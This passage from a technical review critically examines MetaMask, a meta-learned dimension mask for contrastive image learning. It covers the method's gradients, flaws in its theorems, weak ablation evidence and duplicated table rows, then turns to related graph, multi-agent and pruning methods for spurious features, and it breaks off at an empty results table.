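Let Θ stand for the weights of the encoder and the contrastive projector, and let ℓ and ℓ<sub>ω</sub> be learning rates. Steps 3 and 4 are then

$$\Theta_{trial} = \Theta - \ell\,\nabla_{\Theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{con}(\Theta, \omega), \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \ell_\omega\,\frac{d}{d\omega}\,\mathcal{L}_{con}\big(\Theta_{trial}(\omega),\, \omega\big)$$

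The mask affects the second formula directly, by multiplying the representation, and indirectly, through the trial step that produced Θ<sub>trial</sub>. Accounting for the indirect effect means differentiating a gradient, which requires second derivatives. Li and colleagues credit the technique to *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019).

Second derivatives require a lot of extra computation, as well as memory to store intermediate results, as *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) notes. That method differentiates through a training step to learn how to weight generated training examples. A MetaMask epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 210 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for the same two losses without a mask.

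Li and colleagues leave the Barlow Twins loss out of the mask update because they regard it as a stable constraint unrelated to any later task, and because their theory links only the contrastive loss to classification.

Nothing in the update keeps the weights between 0 and 1 or pushes any of them to zero. MetaMask's mask is therefore closer to a set of volume controls than to a set of switches. By the chain rule, the training signal that reaches the encoder through dimension *k* is

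$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k} = \omega_k\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{h}_k}$$

A weight of 0.5 halves this signal if everything else stays the same. Li and colleagues describe this as masking a dimension's gradient contribution.

After training, MetaMask drops the mask and both projectors, and later tasks receive the whole of *h*. It does this because a dimension with harmful content may also hold useful information, and because its theory covers classification but not other uses of the representation. A low weight on a bamboo dimension could therefore only change what the encoder learned to put in that dimension, and would not hide the bamboo from a later bird classifier.

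### A mask update worked by hand

Two numbers can stand in for the encoder. Let *a* = (0.5, 0.2) be the values of two dimensions, and replace the contrastive loss with a simpler one that is lowest when the weighted sum of the values is 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\omega_1 a_1 + \omega_2 a_2 - 1)^2$$

The mask starts at (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.7, so the error is −0.3. The gradient with respect to *a* is the error times the mask, or (−0.3, −0.3). The trial values are therefore (0.53, 0.23), which shrink the error to −0.24.

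For any mask, the error after the trial step is

$$\big(1 - 0.1\,(\omega_1^2 + \omega_2^2)\big)\,(\omega_1 a_1 + \omega_2 a_2 - 1)$$

The first factor is 0.8 at the current mask. Differentiating half the square of this expression gives a mask gradient of −0.24 × (0.8*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + 0.06*ω*<sub>*i*</sub>) for dimension *i*.

| Dimension | Value *a* | 0.8*a* | 0.06*ω* | Mask gradient | Weight after a step of 0.1 |
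|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.110 | 1.011 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.053 | 1.005 |

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so both weights rise, the first about twice as much as the second. The term in *a* gives a larger increase to the weight of the dimension that already does more to lower the loss. The term in *ω* is the same for both dimensions. It arises because larger mask weights make the trial step more effective, much as a higher learning rate would.

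If the calculation ignored the mask's influence on the trial step, the gradient would be (−0.127, −0.055). So in this example the second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, change the gradient's values but not their ranking.

The first dimension could respond to the mallard's bill and the second to the bamboo, or the other way round. The numbers would be the same in both cases, because the update depends on how much a dimension helps reduce the loss, not on what it encodes.

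### Which dimensions gain weight?

A dimension helps lower the contrastive loss if it stays similar across the two views of an image and differs between images. Bamboo, a scanner mark, and the random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to their training images can all meet both conditions. If *h* already encodes such a feature, raising the weight of its dimension can lower the loss, so MetaMask may strengthen a shortcut that ordinary contrastive training has begun to learn.

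Dimensions that change randomly between views have the opposite effect. They make the two views of a picture look different, so lowering their weights tends to reduce the loss. MetaMask could plausibly suppress this noise, which may be enough to improve nearest-neighbour accuracy. But colour distortion also makes the green of the mallard's head unstable, and the update cannot distinguish that useful clue from noise.

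The difficulty arises partly because the trial step and the mask update use the same loss on the same batch. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, the outer loss measures performance on a target task, so the learned weights favour training examples that help with that task. MetaMask has no such outside evidence. Computing its outer loss on labelled pictures from all four bird groups would provide some evidence about bamboo, but someone would have to supply the labels.

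### The defence from shared labels

Li and colleagues answer this concern by assuming, as is common in the theory of self-supervised learning, that two views of an image share the information relevant to its label. They argue that under this assumption, a lower contrastive loss also limits the loss of a later classifier, so a mask that helps with matching should also help with classification.

They take the formal version from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*. Each view *x* must determine a single label *y*, and its partner *x*⁺ must have the same one:

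$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x^+)$$

Wang and colleagues consider this likely to hold in practice, because cropping, colour distortion and flipping rarely change an object's class. It can fail when a crop misses the object, because a crop showing only water could come from a picture of either a waterbird or a landbird. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, warn that overly strong augmentation makes views of different classes overlap.

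The same augmentations may also satisfy the assumption for one later classifier and violate it for another. For example, a close crop of the mallard's head keeps the label "waterbird" but loses the label "forest".

Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't guarantee accurate classification. Wang and colleagues prove this with an encoder that gives both views of each training picture the same vector but spreads the pictures evenly over a sphere without regard to class. This encoder minimizes the contrastive loss, but with *K* classes and many pictures, its classification accuracy is barely above the chance rate of 1/*K*.

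They argue that real training avoids this outcome because different pictures can look alike when heavily cropped. Two cars cropped to their wheels are hard to tell apart, so training to match views of each picture also pulls the two cars together. If such overlaps link all the pictures in a class, the class forms a cluster. But for birds, the overlap may come from a shared background, which would pull the mallard towards landbirds in forests.

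### When the labels agree but the dimensions do not

Shared labels also don't guarantee stable dimensions. Both views of the mallard may be labeled "waterbird", but if one shows the bill and the other the tail, a dimension that detects bills will respond to only one of them, while a dimension that detects bamboo may respond to both.

Suppose a representation has one dimension for bird type and one for background, each equal to +1 or −1. The bird dimension is correct for 85% of views and the background dimension for 95%, and errors are independent between the two views of a picture. All four combinations of bird and background are equally common, and every view keeps the label of its picture. The correlation between views is then 0.7² = 0.49 for the bird dimension and 0.9² = 0.81 for the background dimension.

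Now fix the encoder, leave out the projector, and find the mask that minimises the contrastive loss with cosine similarity, a temperature of 0.5 and a very large number of negatives. Let *p* be the bird dimension's share of the sum of the squared mask weights. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -2\,\big(0.49\,p + 0.81\,(1 - p)\big) + \log\cosh(2p) + \log\cosh\big(2(1 - p)\big)$$

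The first term rewards agreement between the two views. The other two terms come from averaging over negatives, which agree with a given view on each dimension half the time. The function cosh *x* is the average of *e*<sup>*x*</sup> and *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The loss is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.31, where the background dimension has about 1.5 times the weight of the bird dimension.

| Mask (bird, background) | Change in contrastive loss | Variance within each class |
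|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1.5) | −0.06 | 0.85 |
| (1.5, 1) | +0.19 | 0.66 |

The last column gives the average squared distance between a representation, scaled to length 1, and its class average. A mask that gives more weight to the bird would bring waterbirds closer together, but the contrastive loss favours the mask that spreads them further apart. This happens even though the two views always have the same label and the data contain no correlation between bird and background.

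The example leaves out much of MetaMask. In a real network, the encoder could learn a more reliable bird dimension, and the projector could combine several weak ones. If the bird dimension became the more stable of the two, the best mask would give it the larger weight.

### What can a mask change if the projector can undo it?

A projector begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights *V*. With a mask in front, the result is

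$$V(\omega \otimes h) = \big(V\,\mathrm{diag}(\omega)\big)\,h$$

where diag(ω) is a matrix with the mask weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A projector without a mask can therefore produce exactly the same output by multiplying each column of its first matrix by the matching mask weight. Conversely, a projector behind a mask can cancel it by dividing each column by that weight. If the mask multiplies the bamboo dimension by 0.5, doubling one column restores it.

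This works for any mask without zeros, and each of MetaMask's two projectors can do it separately, so such a mask doesn't change which outputs the network can produce or how low its loss can go. Only a weight of exactly zero removes a dimension from the projectors' input, and MetaMask's updates don't particularly tend to produce zeros.

The mask can still change the course of learning. Let *v* be a projector weight, *ω* the mask weight on its input dimension, and *u* = *ωv* the effective weight. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for *v* contains a factor of *ω*, and multiplying *v* by the mask adds another, so *u* changes at a rate proportional to *ω*². Halving *ω* therefore makes the projector learn to use that dimension a quarter as fast.

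The signal to the encoder depends on *u*, the product of the mask weight and *v*. If the mask weight is 0.5 and *v* grows from 1 to 2, *u* returns to 1 and the encoder receives the same signal as it would without a mask. A dimension's gradient contribution can therefore recover while its mask weight stays low.

Some effects of the mask may last. If training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, a dimension with a mask weight of 0.5 needs a projector weight twice as large to compensate, which incurs four times the penalty. Delaying a feature can also matter, because features that the encoder learns early leave less loss for later ones to reduce. A mask could therefore influence whether the encoder learns the bill or only the bamboo. But MetaMask determines the direction of that influence using the same loss, which the encoder can reduce by learning the bamboo.

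The Barlow Twins loss reduces redundancy among a projector's outputs, but the mask weights multiply the dimensions of *h*, which can still be redundant. If ten of those dimensions held copies of the bamboo feature, the mask would have to lower all ten weights to slow the learning of that feature.

Li and colleagues' visualization of CIFAR-10 features shows dimensions that are less alike than SimCLR's, so the loss may somewhat reduce redundancy in *h*. But a dimension can be uncorrelated with the others and still encode both the bird and the background. Lowering its weight then weakens the signal for both.

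### Theorem 5.1: from contrastive loss to classification loss

The theory starts from a result by Wang and colleagues. Let *f* be the encoder, *M* the number of negatives and *K* the number of classes. The classifier in their theorem uses the average representation of each class as that class's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}(f)$ is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct class. If the two views always share a label, then

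$$\mathcal{L}_{con}(f) - \sqrt{V} - \tfrac{1}{2}V - \varepsilon \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f) + \log\frac{M}{K} \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{con}(f) + \sqrt{V} + \varepsilon$$

Here *V* is the variance of the representations within each class, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*. The constant log(*M*/*K*) arises because the contrastive loss compares an image with *M* negatives, while the classifier compares it with *K* classes.

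A low contrastive loss therefore guarantees good classification only if *V* is also small. In a high-dimensional space, the encoder that scatters images without regard to class has a contrastive loss about 1 lower than an encoder that gives every image the same vector. But *V* is also about 1, which cancels the advantage, so the upper bound on the classification loss is no better than chance.

In Theorem 5.1, Li and colleagues adapt this result to a masked representation. Let *g* be the contrastive projector and let Φ(· | *y*) measure the spread within a class. They state that when the mask is optimal,

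$$\mathcal{L}_{con}(g(\tilde{h})) - \sqrt{\Phi(g(\tilde{h}) \mid y)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\sqrt{\Phi([g(\tilde{h})]_k \mid y)} - \varepsilon \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}(h) + \log\frac{M}{D}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(h) + \log\frac{M}{D} \;\leq\; \mathcal{L}_{con}(g(\tilde{h})) + \sqrt{\Phi(g(\tilde{h}) \mid y)} + \varepsilon$$

where $[g(\tilde{h})]_k$ is dimension *k* of the projector's output. In words, the contrastive loss of the masked representation, with an allowance for spread within classes, limits the classification loss of the unmasked representation from above and below. Their appendix derives the gradients of the masked loss but doesn't derive these bounds.

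Wang and colleagues use the same representation throughout their inequality, whereas the adapted version, Theorem 5.1, has the unmasked *h* in the middle term and the projector's output from $\tilde{h}$ in the bounds on either side. The upper bound would carry over to a classifier on *h* that was powerful enough to reproduce the mask and the projector, which a linear probe generally isn't. The lower bound may not carry over, because *h* can hold information that the projector removes, such as rotation in SimCLR. A classifier on *h* could then have a much lower loss than any classifier on the projector's output.

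The constant also changes from log(*M*/*K*) to log(*M*/*D*), where *D* is the number of dimensions. This looks like a slip, and it makes the lower bound false in a simple case. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 512 dimensions and 4,096 negatives, and the encoder gives every image the same vector. The contrastive loss is then log 4,096 = 8.32, the classification loss is log 10 = 2.30, and there is no spread within classes. With log(*M*/*K*), the middle expression is 2.30 + 6.02 = 8.32, which satisfies both bounds. With log(*M*/*D*), it is 2.30 + 2.08 = 4.38, which is below the lower bound of 8.32.

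A third difference is that the published version takes the square root of each dimension's spread before summing over dimensions, while the preprint does not. If Φ measures squared distance, the preprint's sum equals the total variance, as in the original theorem. The square roots can make the lower bound very loose. For example, a total variance of 0.5 divided evenly among 128 dimensions contributes 0.25 without them and 4 with them.

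Correcting the constant and using the same representation throughout would fix most of this. The result would then be Wang and colleagues' theorem applied to a masked network's output. It would hold for any mask, good or bad, so it would give no reason to expect that learning a mask helps.

### Theorem 5.2: less spread within each class

The specific case for the mask rests on Theorem 5.2. Li and colleagues state that when the mask is optimal, it reduces the overall spread within each class, or at least doesn't increase it, and leaves the spread in each separate dimension about the same:

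$$\Phi(g(\tilde{h}) \mid y) \leq \Phi(g(h) \mid y), \qquad \Phi([g(\tilde{h})]_k \mid y) \cong \Phi([g(h)]_k \mid y)$$

If Φ is ordinary variance, these two statements nearly contradict each other. Total variance is the sum of the dimensions' variances, so it can't fall if every dimension keeps its variance. Li and colleagues avoid this by using a different measure in high-dimensional spaces, the negative logarithm of the cosine between a vector and the centre of its class.

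Li and colleagues argue for the second statement by noting that cosine depends on direction, not length, and that multiplying a single coordinate by a positive weight changes only its length. Multiplying several coordinates by different weights changes the direction of the whole vector, so the overall spread can change. But the original bounds rely on ordinary variance, and Li and colleagues don't show that they still hold under the new measure. The new measure is also undefined when the cosine is zero or negative.

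MetaMask's proof then replaces the projector's output with its input, on the grounds that a projector with few layers changes the vectors only slightly. SimCLR's projector suggests otherwise, since it has only two layers yet removed nearly all the detectable information about rotation.

The main support for the inequality itself is a drawing. It splits a masked and an unmasked representation into two dimensions each, and the masked vector points more directly towards the centre of the correct class. Li and colleagues explain that the mask gives more weight to dimensions with discriminative information and less to those with harmful information. If it did, the spread might well fall. But this explanation assumes that minimising the contrastive loss assigns the weights in this way, which is what the theorem has to establish.

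The two-dimensional bird example shows how the inequality can fail. The mask that minimises the contrastive loss favours the background, and the variance within each class rises from 0.76 to 0.85. The example has no projector, so it isn't a full model of MetaMask, but no stated condition on the inequality rules it out.

Adding a trained projector also means that an optimal mask need not reduce anything. The projector can cancel any mask without zeros, so a mask of all ones can reach the same minimum loss as any other. Once the networks are fully trained, that mask is therefore also optimal, and it leaves $\tilde{h}$ equal to *h*. The theorem passes both representations through the same projector, even though that projector was trained on the masked one. A fairer comparison would give the unmasked representation its own projector, which could reproduce the masked network's outputs exactly.

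### Do tighter bounds mean better classification?

Li and colleagues combine the theorems to conclude that MetaMask bounds classification loss more tightly than ordinary contrastive learning, with a smaller upper bound and a larger lower bound. If the mask reduces both the contrastive loss and the spread within classes, the upper bound falls, but the lower bound may not rise, because it contains the contrastive loss minus the terms for spread.

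For example, suppose the mask reduces the contrastive loss from 5.0 to 4.7 and the square root of the spread from 0.8 to 0.7, while the sum over separate dimensions stays the same. The upper bound falls by 0.4, and the lower bound falls by 0.2, from 5.0 − 0.8 = 4.2 to 4.7 − 0.7 = 4.0. The lower bound would rise only if the contrastive loss fell by less than the square root of the spread did, but the mask update is designed to reduce the contrastive loss.

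A higher lower bound wouldn't help a classifier, since it only rules out very low losses. The upper bound is useful, but lowering it doesn't ensure that the loss itself falls. MetaMask and SimCLR also train different encoders, so their bounds apply to different classification losses, and the encoder with the higher upper bound could still classify mallards better.

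## What do MetaMask's experiments show?

In 2022, Li and colleagues tested MetaMask on ordinary object-recognition datasets. They added it to eight existing methods with small encoders and to six with a ResNet-18, and accuracy rose in nearly every comparison. But adding MetaMask to SimCLR also adds the Barlow Twins loss, and adding it to Barlow Twins also adds a contrastive loss. The gains therefore combine the effects of the mask and a second loss.

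### Gains with small and large encoders

The small encoders were a five-layer convolutional network and the same network with two more layers on top. Li and colleagues trained them in batches of only 64 images, with 4,096 stored features from earlier batches as negatives. Across four datasets, MetaMask raised accuracy in 62 of 64 comparisons. The average gain was 3.60 points over SimCLR and 4.95 points over Barlow Twins.

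With a ResNet-18 and nearest-neighbour evaluation, adding MetaMask to SimCLR raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.73% to 86.01%, and adding it to Barlow Twins raised accuracy from 85.72% to 87.53%. However, adding it to BYOL lowered accuracy from 88.05% to 87.53%.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with MetaMask reached 73.9% linear-probe accuracy, compared with 73.2% for Barlow Twins and 74.3% for BYOL. Li and colleagues found ImageNet runs too slow for thorough tuning, so they mostly reused settings from IN-200, a 200-class subset. The 0.7-point lead over Barlow Twins is probably too large to come from the choice of test images alone. If exactly one of the two networks is correct on 15% of the 50,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.17 points. But the 73.2% comes from the original Barlow Twins paper, and Li and colleagues' own Barlow Twins representation scored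 73.3%, which cuts the lead to 0.6 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that MetaMask helps weak encoders more than strong ones, because strong encoders learn fewer harmful dimensions. Their scores support this only when Barlow Twins is the baseline.

| Encoder and dataset | SimCLR (%) | Barlow Twins (%) | MetaMask (%) | Gain over SimCLR | Gain over Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 80.58 | 76.63 | 82.85 | 2.27 | 6.22 |
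| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.73 | 85.72 | 86.01 | 4.28 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69.3 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

MetaMask's gain over SimCLR is larger with the two ResNets than with the five-layer network. A simpler explanation that fits both columns is that MetaMask uses both methods' losses, so it gains most over whichever method does worse on its own. SimCLR does better than Barlow Twins with the five-layer network but worse with the ResNets.

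### How much does the mask add?

To isolate the mask's effect, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both losses but no mask, and another with the mask but without the Barlow Twins loss. They report gains over SimCLR or Barlow Twins, which imply the following accuracies.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-18 (%) | No mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 81.73 | 81.93 |
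| Contrastive and Barlow Twins losses | 85.76 | 86.01 |

The mask adds 0.20 points of accuracy with the contrastive loss alone and 0.25 points with both losses. Adding the Barlow Twins loss without a mask adds 4.03 points, about 94% of MetaMask's total gain over SimCLR. Li and colleagues describe the mask as pivotal because combining the losses improves on Barlow Twins by only 0.04 points, while the full method improves on it by 0.29. Both figures are correct, but they differ by 25 of the 10,000 test images.

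These results have no error bars, and chance could easily produce a difference of 25 images between two separately trained networks. The Barlow Twins baseline scored 85.72% in the main comparison and 85.86% in an experiment on projector width, although the settings may have differed. Repeated runs would reduce the uncertainty. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across random seeds, five runs of each version would give the difference a standard error of about 0.13 points.

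Tuning could also favour the full method. MetaMask did best on CIFAR-10 when the contrastive loss had a weight of α = 100, but Li and colleagues don't report a separate search for the version without a mask, which might do best at a different α.

The mask may matter more with small encoders. With the five-layer network, adding the mask to SimCLR raised accuracy by 1.03 points, and then adding the Barlow Twins loss raised it by another 1.24. This is the best evidence in the paper that the mask helps. However, Li and colleagues tested both losses together without a mask only on the ResNet-18, so we don't know how much the mask contributes to the full method with a small encoder. The paper also lacks this comparison on ImageNet.

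### Equal training time

An epoch of MetaMask takes about two and a half times as long as an epoch with the same two losses and no mask, so training both for the same number of epochs gives MetaMask more computation. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with nearly equal training times on one graphics processor.

| Method | Epochs | Training time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
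| SimCLR | 2,400 | 46 hours | 81.75 |
| Barlow Twins | 2,100 | 46 hours | 85.71 |
| SimCLR and Barlow Twins losses | 2,000 | 47 hours | 85.79 |
| MetaMask | 800 | 46 hours | 86.01 |

MetaMask still leads the combined losses by 0.22 points. The other methods all score within 0.03 points of their results in the earlier comparisons, so longer training evidently would not have closed the gap. The lead could still be due to chance, because it now amounts to 22 images.

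Other ways to use the extra time take less computation. Barlow Twins with 5% dropout scored 86.11%, slightly above MetaMask's 86.01%, without second derivatives. Li and colleagues say dropout can't match MetaMask, but they compare it with the 87.53% score.

### Two scores and some matching rows

The paper therefore contains two MetaMask scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ablation, the equal-time comparison and the SimCLR row of the main table use 86.01%, while the rows for Barlow Twins and BYOL use 87.53%. The full method beats the unmasked combination by 0.25 points using the lower score. Its lead would be 1.77 points using the higher one, but that model may have used a different combination of losses, so the difference could not be attributed to the mask.

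Several entries in the main tables also need explaining, and they are the same in the preprint and in the version that Li and colleagues published in the conference proceedings:

- With small encoders, all eight scores for Barlow Twins plus MetaMask are identical to the scores for CMC plus MetaMask. CMC is an earlier contrastive method.
- With a ResNet-18, all four scores for Barlow Twins plus MetaMask are identical to those for BYOL plus MetaMask.
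- HCL, a contrastive method that favours hard negatives, falls from 46.90% to 46.06% on IN-200 when MetaMask is added, but the table gives this as a gain of 0.55 points.
- The table gives BYOL's average gain as 0.28 points, while its four pairs of scores imply 0.50.

The matching rows could still be correct. Every full MetaMask model uses the Barlow Twins loss, so a model that combines it with CMC's or BYOL's loss could reasonably appear under Barlow Twins or under the other method. Li and colleagues may have trained one model for each pair of rows and entered its scores twice, or they may have made a copying error. Neither version of the paper explains the matches.

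If they did reuse the models, this would also explain the two CIFAR-10 scores, since 86.01% would come from a model built on SimCLR and 87.53% from one built on BYOL. The rise from 85.72% to 87.53% would then include the benefit of adding BYOL, which alone outperforms Barlow Twins. Likewise, part of the 4.95-point average gain over Barlow Twins with small encoders would come from CMC. MetaMask improves on CMC itself by an average of 1.73 points.

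The HCL entry is harder to resolve. The table's average gain for HCL, 0.95 points, agrees with the printed gain of 0.55, which suggests that one of the two accuracies is wrong. If both accuracies are right, the average gain is 0.60. The entry also affects which method scores highest on IN-200. By the printed accuracies, NNCLR without MetaMask leads with 47.10%. If HCL gained 0.55 points from a baseline of 46.90%, HCL with MetaMask would lead with 47.45%.

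These discrepancies reduce the number of independent results behind the claim of consistent improvement. The 64 comparisons with small encoders contain at most 56 separate MetaMask results, and the 24 with a ResNet-18 contain at most 20. The discrepancies don't change the ablation on the ResNet-18, which uses the SimCLR row.

### Wider projectors

Li and colleagues argue that widening the projector produces more harmful dimensions, so a method that suppresses them should hold up better as the projector grows. They tested three projector widths on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They normally lowered the learning rate on a cosine schedule, but also tried MetaMask with a constant rate. The MetaMask accuracies below are calculated from the paper's reported gains over Barlow Twins.

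| Projector outputs | Barlow Twins (%) | MetaMask (%) | MetaMask, constant learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 85.86 | 86.01 | 87.48 |
| 4,096 | 81.97 | 82.61 | 87.81 |
| 8,192 | 61.46 | 70.57 | 87.11 |

With the normal schedule, MetaMask loses more than 15 points between the narrowest and widest projectors, although the MetaMask paper describes the method's performance as relatively consistent. Barlow Twins loses more than 24, so MetaMask reduces the decline but does not prevent it.

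The mask may not be responsible for that advantage. MetaMask also has a contrastive loss with its own projector, which gives the encoder a useful training signal even if the Barlow Twins loss stops working well. Training with both losses and no mask at 8,192 outputs would show how much of the 9.11-point advantage remains, but Li and colleagues ran the two losses without the mask only in the ablation.

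The constant learning rate nearly removes the decline, a much larger effect than the mask had in the ablation. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, constant rate keeps the network from overfitting. They didn't try it on Barlow Twins, which might have benefited just as much. The improvement is also fragile, because MetaMask with a constant rate collapsed abruptly at 16,384 outputs.

### What did the mask mark?

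MetaMask discards its mask after training, but Li and colleagues kept one to examine which dimensions had low weights. They used the model built on SimCLR and treated every dimension with a below-average weight as containing harmful information. They then set random selections of these dimensions to zero, with ten trials at each rate.

A few selections did better than the full representation, which Li and colleagues take as proof that the low-weight dimensions contain harmful content. But choosing the best of many random masks can produce small gains by chance, and they did not apply the same number of masks to the high-weight dimensions. They also note that these masked representations did better on average than Barlow Twins with random masks. That comparison is also inconclusive because the MetaMask representation was better before any masking.

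Removing all the low-weight dimensions reduced accuracy to 79.09%, compared with 86.01% for the full representation. A linear probe on the low-weight dimensions alone reached 56.30%, while guessing would give 10%. So these dimensions hold a good deal of information about the objects, including some that the other dimensions lack. The drop is approximate because the 86.01% probably comes from nearest-neighbour evaluation, while Li and colleagues obtained the other two figures with a linear probe.

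The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the number of low-weight dimensions. When Li and colleagues removed random dimensions from Barlow Twins, accuracy apparently stayed above about 84.6% even with half of them gone. If about half of MetaMask's 512 dimensions had below-average weights, removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing a random half probably would have. If nearly all 512 had below-average weights, 79.09% accuracy from the few that remained would be unremarkable, because such representations are so redundant.

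The threshold marks some dimensions as harmful whether or not any are. A mask of (1.02, 1.01, 0.99, 0.98) has an average weight of 1, so the test would classify its last two dimensions as harmful even though all four have almost the same influence. Without the spread of the learned weights, it is unclear whether the mask weighted some dimensions much more than others or weighted them all nearly equally.

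Li and colleagues attribute the drop to dimensions that hold both useful and harmful information. That is a reasonable argument for not deleting them, but it makes the claim that they are harmful hard to disprove. Li and colleagues count a dimension as harmful if removing it raises accuracy, and as both harmful and useful if removing it lowers accuracy.

They also take the low score of 56.30% as evidence that the mask found the right dimensions. But the low weights could have caused that score. A low weight slows a dimension's training, so these dimensions may have learned less after hundreds of epochs.

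In the two-dimensional example of a mask update, the dimension that already did more to reduce the loss gained more weight. If the same happens in a real network, a dimension that starts slightly behind would get a lower weight, learn more slowly and fall further behind. The final mask would then reflect which dimensions got ahead early in training, even if none of them was harmful.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a new model with the final weights from a MetaMask run, assigned to dimensions at random beforehand and kept fixed. If the low-weight dimensions still had a probe accuracy near 56%, low weights would be enough to explain the result. If they scored much higher, the learned weights would seem to reflect something about the dimensions' content.

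Neither outcome would show whether that content was spurious. Li and colleagues do not plant a spurious feature or label an existing one in any of their experiments, and they report average accuracy on ordinary test images throughout. The low-weight dimensions could contain backgrounds, image noise or parts of the objects. A bird encoder trained with MetaMask might have higher average accuracy and still classify the mallard in the bamboo forest as a landbird.

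### Later uses of learned dimension weights

The closest successor applies the idea to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Ji, Li and colleagues first repeated the random-mask experiment in *Rethinking Dimensional Rationale in Graph Contrastive Learning from Causal Perspective* (2023). They trained GraphCL, a contrastive method for graphs, on a dataset of biochemical molecules and one of social networks, then kept random subsets of the dimensions. As in the image experiments, some subsets did better than the full representation and others did worse.

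Ji and colleagues' method, DRGCL, learns its weights in essentially the same way as MetaMask. They report that it is more accurate and transfers better between datasets than existing graph methods.

The main difference is in how they explain it. Li and colleagues had used "confounder" only in its everyday sense, but Ji and colleagues present the learned weights as a confounder in the causal sense. In their diagram, the weights *R* affect both the graph's representation *E* and the contrastive label *Y*. They propose to remove this influence with a standard formula called backdoor adjustment:

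$$P(Y \mid do(E)) = \sum_r P(Y \mid E, R = r)\, P(R = r)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of *Y* if someone set *E* directly. As an invented example, suppose two sets of weights are equally common overall, and a given representation has the label with probability 0.9 under the first set and 0.5 under the second. The adjusted probability is 0.7. If that representation occurs with the first set 90% of the time, the ordinary conditional probability is 0.86, which reflects the link between *E* and *R* as well as any effect of *E*.

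The formula is sound, but the diagram probably doesn't describe contrastive training. The contrastive label normally indicates which two views came from the same graph, which is fixed when the views are made, before any weights apply. Ji and colleagues argue that the weights influence the label through the anchor, the view the others are compared with. But changing how a network represents the anchor doesn't change which graph it came from. If *R* doesn't affect *Y*, the weights are not a confounder and there is nothing to adjust for.

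Even if the diagram is right, its confounder is part of the training method, not a property of the data. The diagram does not include a spurious feature of a molecule dataset, such as a chemical group that happens to be common among the toxic examples. Adjusting for the weights would not necessarily adjust for that feature.

Another use is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn to act together and exchange messages. *M2I2* uses meta-learning to train a network that estimates how important each dimension of an agent's information is, then chooses what to hide and what to share based on those estimates. The paper reports better performance than earlier methods on a range of multi-agent tasks.

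This setting gives the weights a firmer basis than MetaMask has. *M2I2* measures a dimension's importance partly by how much it contributes to the agents' decisions, so the task provides evidence about what is useful. MetaMask's weights depend only on how well the encoder matches views. Success in multi-agent tasks therefore supports learning dimension weights from a relevant objective, but it is little evidence that the contrastive loss is such an objective. An agent could also learn to rely on a spurious cue that predicted rewards during training.

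Researchers have tried similar combinations of redundancy reduction and learned masks in visual control, where a program chooses actions based on images. Like the other successors, this work aims to improve task performance and does not test the masks on known spurious features. The graph study shares two authors with MetaMask. As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated MetaMask's image results, so the estimate that the mask adds 0.25 points still rests on one published comparison.

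## Do masking and pruning reduce reliance on known spurious features?

Researchers have tested several methods related to MetaMask on datasets where the spurious feature is known. They remove different things, including network weights, image regions, filters and directions in the representation. The extra information they use ranges from none to a background label for every training image. Suppressing the spurious feature is much easier with background labels than with only unlabelled images, so gains from these methods aren't directly comparable.

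### Pruning late layers without labels

LateTVG, the pruning method that Hamidieh and colleagues proposed, uses no labels while training the encoder. One view of the mallard picture goes through the ordinary encoder, and the other goes through a pruned copy. The loss then pulls the two representations together. To make the copy, LateTVG sets the smallest weights to zero in every layer beyond a chosen depth:

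$$\tilde{\theta} = M \odot \theta$$

Here θ holds the encoder's weights, and *M* is 0 for each pruned weight and 1 for the rest. If a late layer had only the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02, pruning half of them would leave 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. Hamidieh and colleagues tried pruning between 50% and 95% of the weights in the last three to five convolutional layers. They keep the unpruned encoder after training so, as in MetaMask, the mask affects what the encoder learns but doesn't remove anything from the finished representation.

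They chose pruning because pruned supervised networks tend to lose accuracy on rare examples first. A pruned copy might therefore represent a mallard in a forest badly, which would raise the loss on that picture and give it more influence over training. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and the main results would look the same if pruning only acted as a general regulariser.

The tests used encoders trained from scratch and linear probes trained on balanced groups. Four of the five datasets are already familiar, and the fifth, Spurious CIFAR-10, adds lines to each picture in a colour that usually matches the class. The table gives results for the best pruning setting for each training method and, for SimSiam, the average of the top five settings.

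| Worst-group accuracy (%) | SimSiam | SimSiam + LateTVG, best | SimSiam + LateTVG, top five | SimCLR | SimCLR + LateTVG, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
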